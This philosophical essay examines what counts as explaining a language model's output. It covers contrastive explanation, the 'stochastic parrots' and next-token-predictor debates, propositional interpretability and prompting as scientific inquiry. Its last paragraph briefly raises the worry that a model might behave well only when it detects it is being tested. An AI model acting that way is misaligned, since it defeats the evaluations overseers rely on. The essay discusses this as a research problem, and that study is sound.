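The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to argue that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", even when the second part goes unstated. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that it was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery stores.

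"Why did the model answer 'Paris'?" is ambiguous in the same way, and the logits make the ambiguity precise. At a temperature of 1,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Lyon})} = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Lyon}}.$$

Anything that raises both cities' logits by the same amount cancels out, so it can't explain why one logit is higher than the other. Here is an invented example, loosely based on features that Anthropic found in Claude. Each column is a possible first word of the answer, and "Sorry" begins a refusal.

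| Contribution to the logit | Paris | Lyon | Berlin | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features for capitals | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Features for France | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Can't answer" features (suppressed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The features for capitals account for the whole difference between Paris and Lyon, and the features for France for the whole difference between Paris and Berlin. To explain why the model answered instead of refusing, we also need the third row. Suppose the "can't answer" features would have added 9 to "Sorry" if the model hadn't recognized the name "France". The refusal would then have won 9 to 7, although Paris would still have been the capital.

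The two questions also have different answers at the world level. The model answers Paris rather than Lyon because the government sits in Paris and writers mention it. It answers instead of refusing because France is a famous country and the developers trained the model to decline only when it lacks the answer. Changing the contrast therefore changes which cause matters, but each question has an answer at both the world level and the mechanism level.

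Other contrasts favor one level. If one model names Ngerulmud as the capital of Palau and another names Koror, no fact about Palau can explain the difference, because Palau is the same for both. We have to look at the models' training or weights. If a single model answers "Paris" for France and "Berlin" for Germany, its architecture, tokenizer and training objective are the same in both cases, and the obvious difference is between the countries.

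### The case for "just a next-token predictor"

Some critics hold that the only accurate description of a language model is that it predicts the next token, and that talk of knowledge or reasoning is a mistake. The best-known version comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the argument is that people normally learn to produce coherent text by communicating with others, which requires them to consider what a listener thinks and means. A language model has never shared its thoughts with a listener, so on this view its text isn't based on an intention to communicate or on a model of the world, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

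Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk indefinitely. But when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

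Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warn psychologists against treating AI systems as theories of the human mind. Tables let sailors predict the tides long before anyone explained them by the moon's gravity. Similarly, a language model that predicts what people do may be a compressed table of human behavior rather than an explanation of it. A correlation between the model's internal activity and brain activity wouldn't show that the two work alike, since the parts of a digital clock correlate with those of an analog clock although the clocks work differently.

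They call current AI systems "decoys", which look like minds but are nothing like them. This claim goes beyond the point about tides and rests on a proof they published with others in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say the proof shows that no feasible amount of computing could train a system to have human-level cognition, though they accept that a system may match people on well-defined tasks.

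The proof concerns human cognition as a whole, so it doesn't help us explain a particular answer. The comparison with a table is more relevant, but it depends on what counts as a table. No table of existing text could have contained the answers to the unpublished physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved. Van Rooij and Guest also count compressed tables that estimate the missing entries, but that definition is so broad that it would cover a system that worked out those entries by doing physics.

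Their point about prediction and explanation also applies to Nardo's view. A list of the world's capitals lets us predict a chatbot's answers about capitals without explaining them, much as a tide table lets us predict the tides. The list becomes part of an explanation only when we add how the facts got into the training texts and from there into the model's weights.

### Pianos and wallpaper cleaner

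In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term *redescription fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that a system can't have some more impressive ability because it can be described in simple terms. By this reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. The conclusion follows only if we also have evidence that a system of that kind can't have the ability.

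Bender and her colleagues avoid this common fallacy by giving a reason why a system trained only on text would lack a model of the world. We can test that reason. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Probes of its internal activity could identify which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited the altered board, so it had learned a model of its small world.

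Freire and colleagues note that the argument also assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to and from speakers' intentions. If a word's meaning lies instead in its relations to other words, a model could learn it from text. They still doubt that today's models understand language as people do, and the Othello result can't settle whether they do.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why anyone who wants the most basic description of a language model would stop at next-token prediction, since underneath, the model only does arithmetic on arrays of numbers. People who say "just a next-token predictor" rather than "just a number cruncher" presumably do so because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens. But developers then fine-tune the model for other purposes, such as answering questions. The three philosophers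 therefore think chatbots are like Play-Doh, which started out as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers noticed that children played with it and began to improve it for play. WD-40, by contrast, remains a product for displacing water because its makers never reformulated it for its other uses.

This argument relies on fine-tuning, so it leaves open whether a model with only pretraining is just a next-token predictor. Another of their examples applies to both pretrained and fine-tuned models. In it, one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first answers questions about pitchers well and questions about whisking eggs badly. Here too, the contrast determines what can serve as an explanation.

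*Deflating Deflationism* sets out two conditions that a debunking explanation must meet. It must compete with the explanation it is meant to replace, so that we can't accept both, and it must be the better of the two. "The model is predicting the next token" usually fails the first condition. For example, a model can predict the token after "2 + 2 =" by adding, in which case it is both predicting and adding. Similarly, an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't normally stop us from also explaining what people do by their beliefs.

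Sometimes the explanations do compete. If a model reports having feelings, its training on people's descriptions of their feelings may fully account for the report, and then we don't need actual feelings to explain it. An old riddle is easier to test. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who should operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which a model could get from reasoning or from familiar text. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was the parent who died, which suggests that their answer came from familiar text.

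*Deflating Deflationism* also argues that "matrix multiplication" and "next-token prediction" are too uninformative to predict what a model will or won't do, and that people apply them only after the fact. This is true of the phrases alone, but researchers who combined next-token prediction with facts about word frequencies predicted that GPT-4 would have trouble with improbable answers.

### Evolution and the brain

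Scott Alexander made a related argument in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped it with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the weights, but the network can use a method that nobody would guess from that objective, such as the twisting curve on which Claude counts characters to predict a line break.

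Alexander also claims that people are next-token predictors at the same level of explanation as models. He relies on *predictive coding*, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. In his simplified example, a child learns to add partly because adding helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is".

This comparison is much more contested than the rest of the essay. Predictive coding is one theory of the brain among several, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning it explains. Alexander calls it a close but not exact analogue of next-token prediction and admits that his example about the teacher is oversimplified. He also mentions brain cells that track location with ring-shaped patterns somewhat like Claude's curve, but the example of the two clocks shows that we can't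 conclude much from such a resemblance. Freire and colleagues write that people learn by moving around in the world and dealing with other people, while a text-based model learns from the writing they leave behind.

Anthropic's study of line breaks is enough to support the main argument without the comparison to the brain, because it shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated method. The counts of 29 and 30 letters show that the objective can still affect the results, much as evolution left people with a taste for sugar.

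### Looking for beliefs in the mechanism

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to describe a model's internals in terms of beliefs, goals and probabilities, an approach he calls *propositional interpretability*. Finding concepts isn't enough, because if the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know whether the model believes a statement or has it as a goal, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war.

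He proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's beliefs and goals as they change. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. The idea goes back to a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers with access to a model can read every number in it.

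Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" broadly enough to include a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, to avoid arguments about whether models have minds. In this sense, a model can believe that Paris is the capital of France even when nobody is asking about it, just as a sleeping person can. According to Chalmers, these standing beliefs are in the model's weights, while the judgments it makes during a run are in its activations.

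Researchers would then need a rule for deciding what a pattern of activity represents. Philosophers have suggested two main kinds. A pattern might represent cats because it occurs when cats are present, which is the sort of evidence probes provide. It might instead represent cats because of its effects, such as making the system talk about cats, which interventions test. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably need both.

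Existing methods fall far short of a thought log. Researchers who edited GPT-J's belief about the Eiffel Tower had to choose the fact in advance. The edit was also incomplete, since a model edited to put the tower in Rome still doesn't name it when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Feng and colleagues came closer in 2024. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match each name with its country. Together, the probes could identify facts such as Greg living in Italy, but only the kinds of facts they had been trained for. A complete log is impossible in any case, because anyone who believes one statement arguably also believes infinitely many others of the form "this statement or that one". Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

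A working log would combine the strengths of both kinds of explanation. If a model has wrongly learned that Koror is the capital of Palau, the log would show a human reader that error, which neither an atlas nor a table of weights would. To help with forecasting, though, the log would have to cover the model's standing beliefs, because a log of what the model is thinking while it answers could predict the answer only slightly in advance.

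### Prompting as an experiment

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend studying models without access to their internals. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets good results, from *prompt science*, which uses prompts to find and test regularities in a model's behavior. The claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on math benchmarks is scientific in this sense because an experiment could prove it wrong.

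Researchers made many of the most important discoveries about language models by studying how the models behave. These include the reversal curse and the finding that models answer better after writing out their reasoning, a practice developers later built into training. Holtzman and Tan argue that interpretability has mostly confirmed ideas people already had. They suggest that if we met intelligent aliens, we would learn things from playing cards with them that we would struggle to learn from dissecting them.

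Prompting a model and studying its internals suit different levels of analysis in Marr's framework. Prompting is best for finding out what a model can do and why training might have taught it that, while studying the internals is best for finding out how the weights do it. Both methods can inform the algorithmic level. For example, the errors that models make in addition and the features inside them both provide evidence about the procedure they use to add.

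A common objection to prompting is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that this is inconvenient for users but informative for scientists, because each change that matters is a clue to what the model responds to. For instance, a misplaced comma might lower a model's accuracy because careless punctuation went with wrong answers in its training text. The reply is fair when the goal is discovery, but it doesn't much help someone trying to predict the model's answers, because if a comma can change the answer, success on a hundred wordings doesn't guarantee success on the next.

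Their claim about interpretability is also a little too strong. The researchers got the idea of disrupting Claude's line breaks with "@@" from its attention patterns, although they needed a prompt to test it.

### When the levels lead to different predictions

If explanations at different levels can all be true, we don't need to argue over whether geography or vector arithmetic is the real reason a model outputs "Paris". But anyone predicting the model's output still has to choose between two explanations when they lead to different predictions, as the line-wrapping rule and the account of Claude's counting heads did for "@@".

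When the two levels give conflicting predictions, a forecaster has more reason to trust whichever explanation has already passed tests on similar inputs, and for many outputs today that is the world-level one. The network's computation determines the output probabilities, but carrying out all of it means running the model, not forecasting its output. Any mechanism-level explanation simple enough to use leaves things out. Anthropic's account of the Dallas question, for example, doesn't explain why the model attends to "Dallas". Such an explanation has its own unstated conditions, like the rigidity of the peg, and they too may fail on a new input.

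Accepting several levels of explanation also doesn't settle where researchers should spend their time, which depends on what they need to find out and what other methods they have. They can find out which capitals a model gets wrong by asking it for all of them. But if they worry that a model behaves well only when it detects that people are testing it, more tests of the same kind can't alone settle the question. For that problem, a way to read the model's goals from its weights would be very valuable, even if it took decades to develop and never improved predictions about geography.
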